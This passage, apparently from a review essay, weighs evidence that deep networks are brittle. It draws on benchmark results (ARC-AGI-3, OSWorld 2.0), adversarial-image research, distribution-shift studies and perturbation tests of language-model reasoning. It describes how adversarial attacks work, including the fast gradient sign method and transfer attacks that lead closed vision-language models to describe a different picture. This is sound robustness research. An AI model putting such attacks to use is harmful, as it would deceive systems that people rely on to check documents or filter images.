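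Better memory can therefore raise the score without any change to the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes the effect of the same two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With them, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning setting at "none". According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, this was 34 points above Astra's best result on the Standard harness.

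The 62.7 per cent figure is the right one for comparing models, because every model gets the same minimal setup. News reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent from the Standard harness. The 99.9 per cent figure is more relevant to what a deep network can do when the software around it lets it remember what it has worked out. It does not come from strategies that people wrote for particular games. Before the release, the foundation had tested a harness with strategies of that kind, which raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

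ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the Standard harness, the model invented a compact notation for objects, positions and planned moves. On the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels than the typical person who completed them. ARC Prize had predicted that AI would continue to need more actions than people, and it acknowledges that this is no longer so. Its claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

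These results show that a deep network can succeed without knowing the rules in advance. Astra had to discover both the rules and the goal, and it usually did so efficiently. ARC Prize does not address whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games, though it suspects this happened with the earlier puzzles. OpenAI was clearly following the benchmark by July. Practice on similar games would make the result less impressive, but the secret games would still have required some adaptation.

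However, the games are still closed. Their rules never change, nothing happens between the player's turns, and the software detects exactly when a level is complete. ARC Prize calls the mechanics and goals deterministic and closed-ended, and says it is not claiming Astra is AGI. ARC-AGI-3 has all four features of a closed environment listed in the table, although it hides two of them from the player.

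### Long tasks on a computer

In March the foundation gave its own, more precise version of the premise. It argued that current reasoning models can automate work in any field where the underlying model has enough knowledge and there is exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Programming fits well because developers can run and test code. The foundation credits this kind of reasoning with making coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex commercially successful.

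Six months later, Astra's results weakened the first condition, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 require almost no specialist knowledge. The results did not affect the second condition, because the games give exact feedback. Much ordinary work lacks such feedback; for example, a program can pass every test and still not be what the customer needed.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, goes part of the way towards such work. It has 108 tasks on a working computer desktop, and the typical task would take a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, reading the right amount from messy receipts, tracing orders through email and bank records, and finding employee details in an old report. A new email changes the task while the agent is working, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking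 a simulated user.

The best agent at the June release, based on Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks and earned, on average, 54.8 per cent of the available credit for partial progress. The gap is large because an agent must pass every check to complete a task, and there are about 27 checks per task. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of passing each one independently would complete only 0.95²⁷, or about 25 per cent, of such tasks. A low completion rate can therefore come from occasional slips in otherwise competent work.

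According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents could operate the programs and write code well enough, but they failed in recurring ways. They forgot conditions stated at the start, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and correcting their own mistakes. They struggled most when they had to work out something the screen did not show, or when the situation changed.

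This supports the critics, because closed environments leave out hidden information and changing conditions. But the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* are also very long, and completion fell towards zero on the longest ones. The same model scored 83.5 per cent on an updated form of the original OSWorld, where the typical task takes a person two minutes. Its lower score on *OSWorld 2.0* could therefore come from the length of the tasks as well as their openness.

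Later scores are higher but hard to compare. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 21.2 per cent full completion for a model with more than a trillion parameters. The tracking site Steel.dev lists 31.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 32.0 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The Claude score comes from a run by Snorkel AI, which helped to create the benchmark, and Meta reported its own score. Anthropic reported 41.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, but on modified tasks with modified grading. OpenAI's 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score on a subset of the tasks, so it cannot be compared with the other figures.

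Even *OSWorld 2.0* is partly closed. Its websites are private copies, its user is a program with a fixed set of answers, and its creators decided in advance what would count as success. They also removed tasks that remained ambiguous, whereas an office worker often has to decide what an ambiguous request means.

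## Small changes to images

The fourth premise is that small changes in conditions make deep networks fail. Researchers have measured this longest in image recognition, where they can alter a picture by a known amount and ask people whether the change should matter. The results depend on the kind of change and on whether someone chose it to make the network fail.

### Kinds of change

Let P(x, y) be how often a picture x with the correct label y turns up. It breaks down in two ways:

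P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

In covariate shift, the distribution of pictures, P(x), changes, but the correct label for any given picture does not, so P(y | x) stays the same. For example, the barred 7 is rarer on American envelopes than on European ones, but it is a 7 on both.

In label shift, the mix of labels P(y) changes, but the images for each label look the same as before. Suppose a 1 and a 7 are equally likely to produce a certain smudge. If 1s and 7s are equally common, the smudge is equally likely to be either. In a district with nine 1s for every 7, the smudge is a 1 with probability 0.9, and a network trained on the even mix will misread more smudges than necessary.

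In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. Many Europeans write a 1 with a long upstroke, which an American may read as a 7. The correct label for the same mark then depends on who wrote it, so nobody can determine the label from the mark alone. The tests below mostly concern covariate shift.

A network's accuracy on changed images also depends on how the change is chosen. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes average performance over naturally occurring changes from performance under the worst small change an adversary can find. Suppose each picture has 1,000 possible small changes and exactly one of them fools the network. The network is then right 99.9 per cent of the time if the change is random, but always wrong if an adversary picks it.

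### How tiny changes add up

The best-known explanation of adversarial examples comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It starts with a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. An attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the sum as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight. Each input then contributes ε times the size of its weight. If m is the mean size of the weights, the total change is

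ε × m × n

With 1,000 inputs, a mean weight size of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the sum moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. This raises a total of −0.4 to 0.6, enough to turn on a neuron that was off, even though no single input has changed noticeably.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.1 and each of the 1,000 inputs moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the sum typically moves by about 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or 0.03. The attack is about 30 times as strong as random noise that looks equally faint. A network can therefore handle noise well and still be easy to fool on purpose.

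A deep network is not a single weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that it behaves enough like one for the same trick to work. In their fast gradient sign method, backpropagation works out how the error J would change if each pixel changed a little, and the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the error:

change = ε × sign(∂J/∂x)

This method adjusts the picture to increase the error, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce it. On a set of handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, the method made one deep network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. A change of that size is easy to see, though people can still read the digits. An invisible change to an ordinary photograph altered another network's answer.

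Linear classifiers have this weakness too. One that told 3s from 7s with 1.6 per cent error got 99 per cent of the altered digits wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore thought it somewhat misguided to single out deep networks, which, unlike linear classifiers, can at least represent a function that resists such attacks. When they trained a network on adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones, its error on new attacks fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, as the calculation above would suggest, and left the error at 86.2 per cent.

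*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. But the explanation has gaps. Its formula makes the damage grow in proportion to the number of inputs only if the weights stay the same size, and engineers usually give networks with more inputs smaller starting weights.

The linear explanation has a more direct problem. A network whose neurons return either their total or zero is exactly linear as long as the same neurons stay on, and the explanation assumes that an adversarial image is close enough to the original for the network to be roughly linear between them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight path from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crossed many separate linear regions, significantly more than paths in random directions did. The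 fast gradient sign method plainly finds harmful changes, but these results cast doubt on the standard account of why those changes are harmful.

### New photographs of familiar objects

Image data can shift naturally, without an attacker. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test for ImageNet by repeating the steps used to make the original. They took pictures uploaded to the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, at around the same time, and paid online workers to pick out those that showed the right object. They then selected 10,000 images that workers had picked about as often as the images in the original test.

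Every network did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and that of AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. The ranking hardly changed, so the networks had not simply become tuned to the old test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built another test from only the images that workers picked most often, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original. Choosing different sets of correctly labelled images therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

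The drop looked like strong evidence of brittleness, because nobody had set out to make the new pictures different. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that most of the drop came from bias in how the new pictures were selected. Recht's team had asked as few as ten workers about each picture, so the scores were noisy, and the pool of new candidates contained many poor pictures. A new picture that eight out of ten workers picked was therefore more likely than an original with the same score to be a mediocre picture that had scored well by chance.

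Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new workers, who picked the original pictures 85.2 per cent of the time and the new ones 80.7 per cent. After correcting for the bias, they could not explain 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop. So most of the drop came from pictures that were also harder for people, which is a much less damaging result for the networks.

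Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, deliberately varied how objects were photographed. Photographs on the web tend to show objects in typical places and positions, such as a chair standing upright in a dining room, and a network can learn to rely on this. The team asked nearly 6,000 online workers to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app gave each worker a randomly chosen room, object orientation and camera position. After checking the images, the team kept 50,000 of them, showing 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

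On those shared categories, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 did 40 to 45 per cent worse than on ImageNet. Later networks did better on both tests, but the gap stayed large. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that Barbu and colleagues had shown the networks whole scenes, often containing several objects, and had marked an answer wrong if it named another object in the scene. When Borji isolated the right object, the networks recovered around 10 to 15 per cent of the lost performance, but the remaining drop was still drastic.

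ObjectNet is good evidence that these networks depended on typical settings. It is weaker evidence that the slightest change may cause failure, because a teapot lying on its side on a bathroom floor is not a slight change.

### Noise, blur and shifts of one pixel

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested milder changes with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's pictures, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression. Each comes in five strengths. Because some corruptions do more damage than others, they divide a network's error by AlexNet's error on the same pictures:

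corruption error = (sum of the network's errors at the five strengths) / (sum of AlexNet's errors at the five strengths)

ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, made 55 per cent as many errors as AlexNet on clean pictures and, on average, 77 per cent as many on corrupted ones. The improvement was large for changes in brightness (57 per cent) but small for frosted-glass blur (89 per cent). Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that networks had become more accurate overall, but that corruption still added about as much to their error rates as before.

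In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six networks on 1,000 pictures, moving each picture by one pixel. People could not see the difference, but in the worst case a network's top answer had a nearly 30 per cent chance of changing.

That figure comes from an unusual setup in which the researchers shrank each picture, placed it on a black background and then moved it. When they instead cropped the picture, as engineers do during training, and moved the crop by one pixel, the answer changed 5 to 14 per cent of the time in the five networks with listed results. That is still a high rate for an invisible change that wasn't designed to cause errors.

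The weakness is surprising because convolutional networks apply the same feature detectors at every position, so moving the picture should just move their responses. But most of these networks keep only some of the positions as signals pass from layer to layer. Suppose a detector responds only when an edge is exactly in the centre of its view, and the next layer keeps every second position. An edge at position 10 is kept, but after a shift of one pixel it is at position 11 and is lost. One network in the study kept only every 60th position in each direction by its last layers, so the theory guarantees an unchanged answer for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

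Engineers also train networks on randomly shifted crops, but according to Azulay and Weiss, this teaches a network to ignore shifts only in pictures that resemble its training pictures.

### People and networks on the same pictures

A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three networks on the same pictures, distorted in twelve ways. In a laboratory study of nearly 83,000 trials, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. They did about as well as the networks when only the colours changed, but better on the other distortions, and much better on noise, blur and rotation. Under strong noise, one network classified almost every picture as a bottle.

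The team then trained networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on a given distortion could beat people on it, but often did poorly on other distortions. One network learned to recognize pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, but did no better than guessing on a different kind of noise that looks much the same to people. The people in the experiment did well on some distortions they had never seen before, so good performance on unfamiliar distortions is possible.

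*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) was a larger comparison, run three years later by many of the same researchers. It tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and most of the earlier distortions. The best networks now matched or beat people on most of the sets. One transformer trained on 14 million images was more accurate than people on average across all 17 sets.

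People again had only a fifth of a second per picture, so the result does not show that networks beat people who can take their time. Networks and people also tended to get different pictures wrong. But on the kind of test that had produced the best evidence of brittleness in 2018, most of the difference in accuracy between them had disappeared.

More training data made the biggest difference. Fairly standard networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images did far better than those trained on ImageNet's roughly one million. Training against adversarial examples can help networks handle adversarial changes, but the more of it a network had received, the worse it coped with random distortions. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees halved the accuracy of adversarially trained networks.

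### Effective robustness and CLIP

A network that does well on shifted pictures may simply be a better network. To separate robustness from general accuracy, researchers compare a network's score with the one that its accuracy on the ordinary test would lead them to expect. Recht and colleagues found that the networks they tested lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

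A network that scores 72 per cent on the original test should therefore score about 60 per cent on the new one. If it scores 70 per cent, the 10 points above the line are its effective robustness. A network that scores 80 per cent on the original test and 69 per cent on the new one has almost none, because the line predicts 68.6. Recht and colleagues also used CIFAR-10, a smaller set of pictures, to test a network hardened against adversarial examples, and its score fell almost exactly on the line for that set.

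CLIP, a network that OpenAI released in 2021, became the best-known exception to such trends. It learns by matching pictures with their captions. To classify a photograph, it compares it with a short description of each category, so it can take a test without training on that test's labelled examples. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) reports that CLIP's developers argued that such broad training, and testing networks on tasks they had not practised, would encourage more robust systems.

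CLIP was trained with captions instead of fixed labels, and on a much wider range of pictures. The results from 2021 suggest that the wider range matters more than the captions. Geirhos and colleagues included CLIP in their comparison, but they also found large gains in networks trained on large sets of pictures without captions.

Broad training could produce gains of this kind in two ways. It may teach a network more about what makes a dog a dog, so that the network copes with new kinds of picture, or it may cover so many kinds of picture that the test pictures are no longer new. The 17 sets of altered pictures were designed to be unfamiliar to networks trained on ImageNet, which contains mostly ordinary photographs, but training pictures from all over the web probably include plenty of sketches and silhouettes. The salt-and-pepper result also favours the second explanation, since it shows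 how much a network's score can depend on whether it was trained on that exact distortion.

Familiarity cannot easily explain everything, though. Several of the 17 sets use laboratory distortions that hardly anyone posts online, such as mathematically scrambling the fine structure of a picture. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a clear case of transfer in a group of networks called SimCLR. These networks' training included crops, flips, blurring and colour changes, but they also did unusually well on noise and low contrast. Ordinary networks trained with the same mixture of changes showed the same benefit. Training on a varied mixture can improve how a network handles distortions outside that mixture, even though training on a single distortion may help only with that one.

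Researchers can test the two explanations by removing every picture that resembles the test images from the training data, retraining the network and measuring how much of the gain remains. The answer hardly matters for many practical purposes, because a network trained on nearly everything will rarely be given anything new, but it matters more for general intelligence. If broad training only makes more things familiar, networks will stay brittle on anything unlike their training data, as the critics say. If it also improves generalization, brittleness is partly caused by narrow training. On the evidence above, broad training probably does both, and familiarity may account for much of the gain on sketches and silhouettes.

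### Natural shifts in recent networks

Large training sets have reduced, but not eliminated, vision networks' sensitivity to one-pixel shifts. Shifman and Weiss tested DINOv2, a network trained on a very large collection of images, and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on about 2 billion images. They simulated a slight turn of the camera by removing one column of pixels from one side of the picture and adding a new column on the other. DINOv2 kept the same label 97.6 per cent of the time after a random one-pixel shift, compared with 94.5 per cent for the older ResNet-50. OpenCLIP did no better than ResNet-50, at 94.4 per cent.

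The networks' internal descriptions of the pictures changed more than the labels did. Shifman and Weiss used each description to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same kind of object. At least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed which picture was most similar for 38 per cent of pictures with DINOv2 and 43 per cent with OpenCLIP. Many other systems use these descriptions as their input, so the changes could matter even if they are harmless in some uses.

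A simple fix removed most of the instability. Before running the network, a program scores every possible crop of the picture by a fixed rule and passes on only the highest-scoring one. If the camera moves slightly, the same crop usually scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same input. The rule doesn't have to be good at finding the object. With this step, the share of pictures for which some one-pixel shift could change DINOv2's label fell from 6.5 per cent to less than 1.5 per cent, while accuracy dropped by less than 2 points. The network needed no further training.

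Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, must handle a wider range of changes. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of these models, warns that models that do well on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts, screenshots or photographs taken in unusual lighting. It also describes the opposite failure, in which swapping the colours of two objects or editing a number in a chart changes the right answer, but the model often gives the same one. Such a model would look very stable in a test that only counted how often its answers changed.

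*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) finds evidence in earlier studies that vision-language models can be fragile when their input is corrupted, but adds that those studies mostly test how well a model perceives a picture rather than how reliably it reasons about one. Many of the newer failures may therefore occur during reasoning, which the blur and noise tests don't examine.

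*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) examines pictures that fall between natural and adversarial change. Some were unaltered photographs collected because networks got them wrong. Others had misleading words written on them, such as an apple with a label reading "orange". A third group came from descriptions in ordinary language chosen to cause errors, and these significantly reduced CLIP's performance. Versions of CLIP hardened against adversarial examples were sometimes even more vulnerable to such pictures, much like the hardened networks of 2021.

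These studies support a moderate form of the fourth premise. Natural changes to images still cause errors in networks trained on very large image collections, but the smallest changes usually don't affect the network's label.

### Attacks on recent vision-language models

Attackers usually cannot see a commercial model's weights, so they cannot use the fast gradient sign method on it directly. But Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed that an image designed to fool one network often fools others. Attackers therefore design the image on models they can inspect and then try it on the commercial one.

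*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used this approach on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The aim was to make a model describe a completely different picture from the one a person would see. For example, an attacker might alter a photograph of a dog so that the model describes a particular street scene. As *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) explains, researchers measure how similar the model's answer is to the one they want, and count the attack as a success if the similarity passes a threshold.

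With a strict threshold of 0.9, the attack succeeded 3.8 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4, 4.0 per cent against Gemini 3 Flash and 12.1 per cent against Claude Opus 4.6. Letting the models reason before answering did not clearly help, as the rate fell to 3.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 but rose to 15.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

These rates are low compared with the 89.4 per cent of 2014, but the tests are very different. The attackers in 2014 could use the network's error slopes, and any wrong answer counted, whereas those in 2026 had no access to the model and needed one particular wrong answer. A looser threshold would also have counted more attempts as successes. The attacks are improving too. An older method succeeded 3.0 per cent of the time against the same version of Claude Opus 4.6, about a quarter as often as the new one.

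Smaller models that anyone can download did much worse, though their test was easier for the attacker. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered 5,000 pairs of pictures and captions, using a different model to design the changes, and asked each model whether the picture matched the caption. Three existing attacks succeeded between 50 and 67 per cent of the time against two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and about 90 per cent of the time against LLaVA-Mistral-7B. The test was easier because the attackers could alter the captions as well as the pictures, and because a yes-or-no question is easier to get wrong than a full description. Small models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series resisted the attacks better than small models from the earlier GPT-4.1 series.

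Adversarial examples remain an unsolved problem more than ten years after Goodfellow and colleagues described a fast way to make them. For anyone who relies on a model to check documents or filter images, even a 4 per cent success rate for attacks is serious, because an attacker can prepare many images and needs only one to work. The rate is a much weaker guide to how the same model will perform with a scratched lens or in fog.

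## Small changes to language and reasoning problems

Researchers can measure a change to a picture in pixels, but text has no comparable scale. Replacing one word in a question may or may not change its meaning. Researchers therefore test language models by taking problems with known answers, changing something that should not make them harder, and comparing the scores. If the fourth premise is right, the scores should drop sharply.

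### One problem changed in several ways

Take this problem: "A bakery packs 6 trays with 14 rolls each and sells 50 rolls before noon. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 6 × 14 − 50 = 34. A tester could change it as follows:

| Change | New version | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The bakery becomes a canteen | 34 |
| Numbers | 7 trays with 13 rolls each, and 45 rolls sold | 46 |
| Wording | "By noon a bakery has sold 50 of the rolls it packed on 6 trays, 14 to a tray. How many remain?" | 34 |
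| Irrelevant detail | The problem adds "Four of the trays are blue" | 34 |
| Harder question | "How many trays does the bakery need for the rolls that are left?" | 3 |

A model's score can fall for several reasons. It may have memorised the original problem, because popular tests circulate on the web and can end up in training data, which is known as contamination. Such a model does worse on any new version, however easy. A model may also be sensitive to wording, so that it solves one new version and fails another that is no harder. The change may also make the problem harder, as in the question about trays. Changing the numbers can do this by accident, since 67 × 148 is harder than 6 × 14.

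If a model's score drops because the wording changed, the model has the brittleness that the critics describe. The score can also drop because contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, inflated the original score, or because the changed problem is harder.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known test of this kind uses GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems. Most models did worse than on the originals. Microsoft's small Phi-2 fell from 53 to 41.4 per cent, and a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 87 to 79.1. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, hardly changed, from 95 to 94.9. Changing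 the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

Adding irrelevant details lowered scores much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On problems with such additions, GPT-4o scored 63.1 per cent, o1-preview 77.4 per cent and the small Phi-3-mini 18 per cent. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

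The smaller drops are hard to interpret, because each original score came from just 100 problems. A standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a measurement. For a model that scores p₁ and p₂ on two independent sets of n problems, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

If a model gets 90 per cent on one set of 100 problems and 86 per cent on another, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0009 + 0.0012), or about 4.6 percentage points. The 4-point difference is less than one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors, which here is about 9 points. A 4-point difference would meet that standard if each set had about 530 problems.

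Writing thousands of variants only partly helps. Even if the second set had 5,000 independent problems, the standard error of the difference between the scores would be 3 points, because the first score would still come from 100 problems. The GSM-Symbolic variants also aren't independent, since each group of 50 shares a template.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Ivanova and colleagues, tested whether each model's drop in score was larger than chance would explain. Only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems, and one, Llama3-8B, did significantly better. Some of these results are doubtful, because the published table gives Llama3-8B and a version with further training the same score on the new problems, 74.6 per cent, although they scored 61 and 74 on the originals. The table contains similar coincidences for other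 pairs of models, which may be copying errors.

The irrelevant details were different, because with those, every model did significantly worse.

Ivanova and colleagues also found signs that the new problems were harder. In a published template about toys, the total ranged from 100 to 500, while the original total was 62. They measured how often Phi-3.5-mini, another small Microsoft model, made mistakes in addition, and estimated that it would get all three of the template's calculations right 82.1 per cent of the time with the new numbers and 86.6 per cent with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is almost as large as the 5.9 points the model lost across all the problems, although one template isn't enough to show that the same was true of the rest.

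Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked this by rerunning 20 of the models. After allowing for some templates being harder than others, they found a significant effect in 8 models. The numbers in the new problems were larger overall, although the original paper had claimed that their range had not grown significantly. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the larger numbers, the effect was no longer significant in 4 of those 8 models.

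The remaining drops had different causes. Phi-2's disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it understood the problems but calculated badly. For two other models, including the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. This is some evidence for contamination or imitation, but only in a few small models. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent.

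### Average scores and reliability

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) used a much simpler problem. The model is told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers wrote four versions with different small numbers and gave each one to a model many times.

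GPT-4 almost always failed when Alice had four sisters and one brother, but almost always succeeded when she had four brothers and one sister. Each version had 60 trials, so the standard error of a success rate was at most 6.5 points, too small for chance to explain the difference. Difficult arithmetic can't explain it either, since no version needed anything harder than 6 + 1. The models also did well when the story stayed the same but the question asked for the total number of girls, which has the same answer. Taking the most common of many answers did not help on the difficult versions, because the most common answer was wrong.

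This is stronger evidence of brittleness than the small drops on GSM-Symbolic, but it is narrower. It shows how unreliable models were on one riddle and a few variants, not how often such riddles occur. The models are old now, although Nezhurina and colleagues also saw performance fluctuate strongly on some versions of the problem in two early reasoning models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1. A newer model that solves the riddle might have learned the answer from the many online discussions of it.

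GPT-4's results also show why a high average does not guarantee reliability. Suppose two models each take ten problems in ten versions, and each gets 90 of the 100 answers right. One model fails every version of a single problem and solves every version of the other nine. The other fails one version of each problem. The first model is reliable on nine problems and the second on none. A user could learn which problem not to give the first model, but couldn't avoid the second model's errors this way.

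Mirzadeh and colleagues relied on this distinction when they replied to their statistical critics. They accepted that, on the critics' assumptions, the drops on GSM-Symbolic were not significant. But those assumptions treat each answer as a weighted coin toss, and Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that someone who understands a problem doesn't solve it only 90 per cent of the time. A pupil who can solve it should also solve it with different names, apart from rare slips. Gemma 2, however, failed some renamed versions of problems it had solved.

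This is a reasonable standard, and it applies even if the average doesn't fall. But people make careless mistakes too, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did not measure how often, so their results show that the models were unreliable but not that they were less reliable than pupils.

### Problems that really get harder

Some tests make problems harder on purpose. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) takes problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and changes each one in two ways. A simple change leaves the solution method intact, while a hard change keeps the text similar but makes the old method fail, so the solver needs a more difficult one. In the bakery problem, asking about trays instead of rolls is a hard change, because the old method gives 34 and the correct answer is 3.

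Accuracy may drop after a hard change because the model cannot find the new method, which is a limit on its ability, or because it does not detect that it needs one, which is closer to brittleness. The wrong answers help to distinguish these causes. A model that answers 34 to the question about trays has probably repeated the familiar method, while one that answers 2 has divided, as it should, but left out the last, partly filled tray.

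A dispute in 2025 was also about difficulty. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which shares four authors with the GSM-Symbolic paper, used puzzles that can be made any size to compare reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with similar models that do not. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The paper concluded that reasoning models run into the same fundamental limits as ordinary ones.

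One of the variables was the number of disks in a puzzle. In the classic disk puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes

2ᴺ − 1 moves

Solving the Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves with 10 disks and 32,767 with 15. If each move takes five tokens to write, the 15-disk solution needs more than 160,000 tokens, so a model can reach its token limit while following the right method.

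*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that the models showed some awareness of their own limits, and that the automatic grading could not distinguish a model that was unable to solve a puzzle from one that could not write out the whole solution. It added that the grading could overlook impossible puzzles. A river-crossing puzzle, for example, can become impossible when more people are added but the boat stays the same size. Finally, it argued that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. The disk puzzle has a long solution but a simple rule, and a model could show that it knows the rule by writing a short program.

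Even without a limit on length, occasional errors add up, as they can on the long tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. A model that makes each move correctly with probability 0.999 solves the 10-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, about 36 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰²³), and it almost never solves the 15-disk puzzle.

Given these objections, the puzzle results don't prove a fundamental limit on reasoning. They still matter, because a model that can't carry out a long procedure without mistakes is less useful than one that can. But they provide little evidence for the fourth premise, because the puzzles were made larger rather than changed slightly.

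### Irrelevant details in 2026

The newest models in the available tests include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which already have successors. Their results depend heavily on the kind of change made to the problems.

A LessWrong forum post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), repeated the test with irrelevant details on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original problems with added details were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new details for 945 problems. At first, accuracy dropped about as much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each detail was irrelevant, and the final test kept only the 117 problems that passed. On these, the models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which chance could explain.

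Many of the rejected details were ambiguous. One problem said that three of a basketball player's baskets later turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which would plausibly change his total. The small kiwis are a milder case, but a reader might still leave them out, assuming they were mentioned for a reason. The original test may have counted reasonable guesses as failures of reasoning.

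GPT-4o's drop also disappeared, even though the model was the same version that existed in 2024. So the change since then probably comes more from a cleaner test than from better models.

The check could also have made the test too easy. It used a language model to classify details as irrelevant, and this may have removed the ones that mislead language models. That is less likely because the drops were still not significant when a second model kept about three times as many details. But with only 117 problems, a score of 95 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points, so the test could have missed a modest drop.

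Ambiguous wording doesn't explain every error from 2024, either. One problem listed what school supplies cost now, mentioned that prices had been 10 per cent lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now. OpenAI's o1-preview wrongly took 10 per cent off the current prices.

Recent models also cope well when they are given a partial solution that contains mistakes. In two tests in *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), such mistakes changed the scores of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash by at most one point. Some models found the mistake, corrected it and reached the right answer.

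### Scrambled text and changed programs

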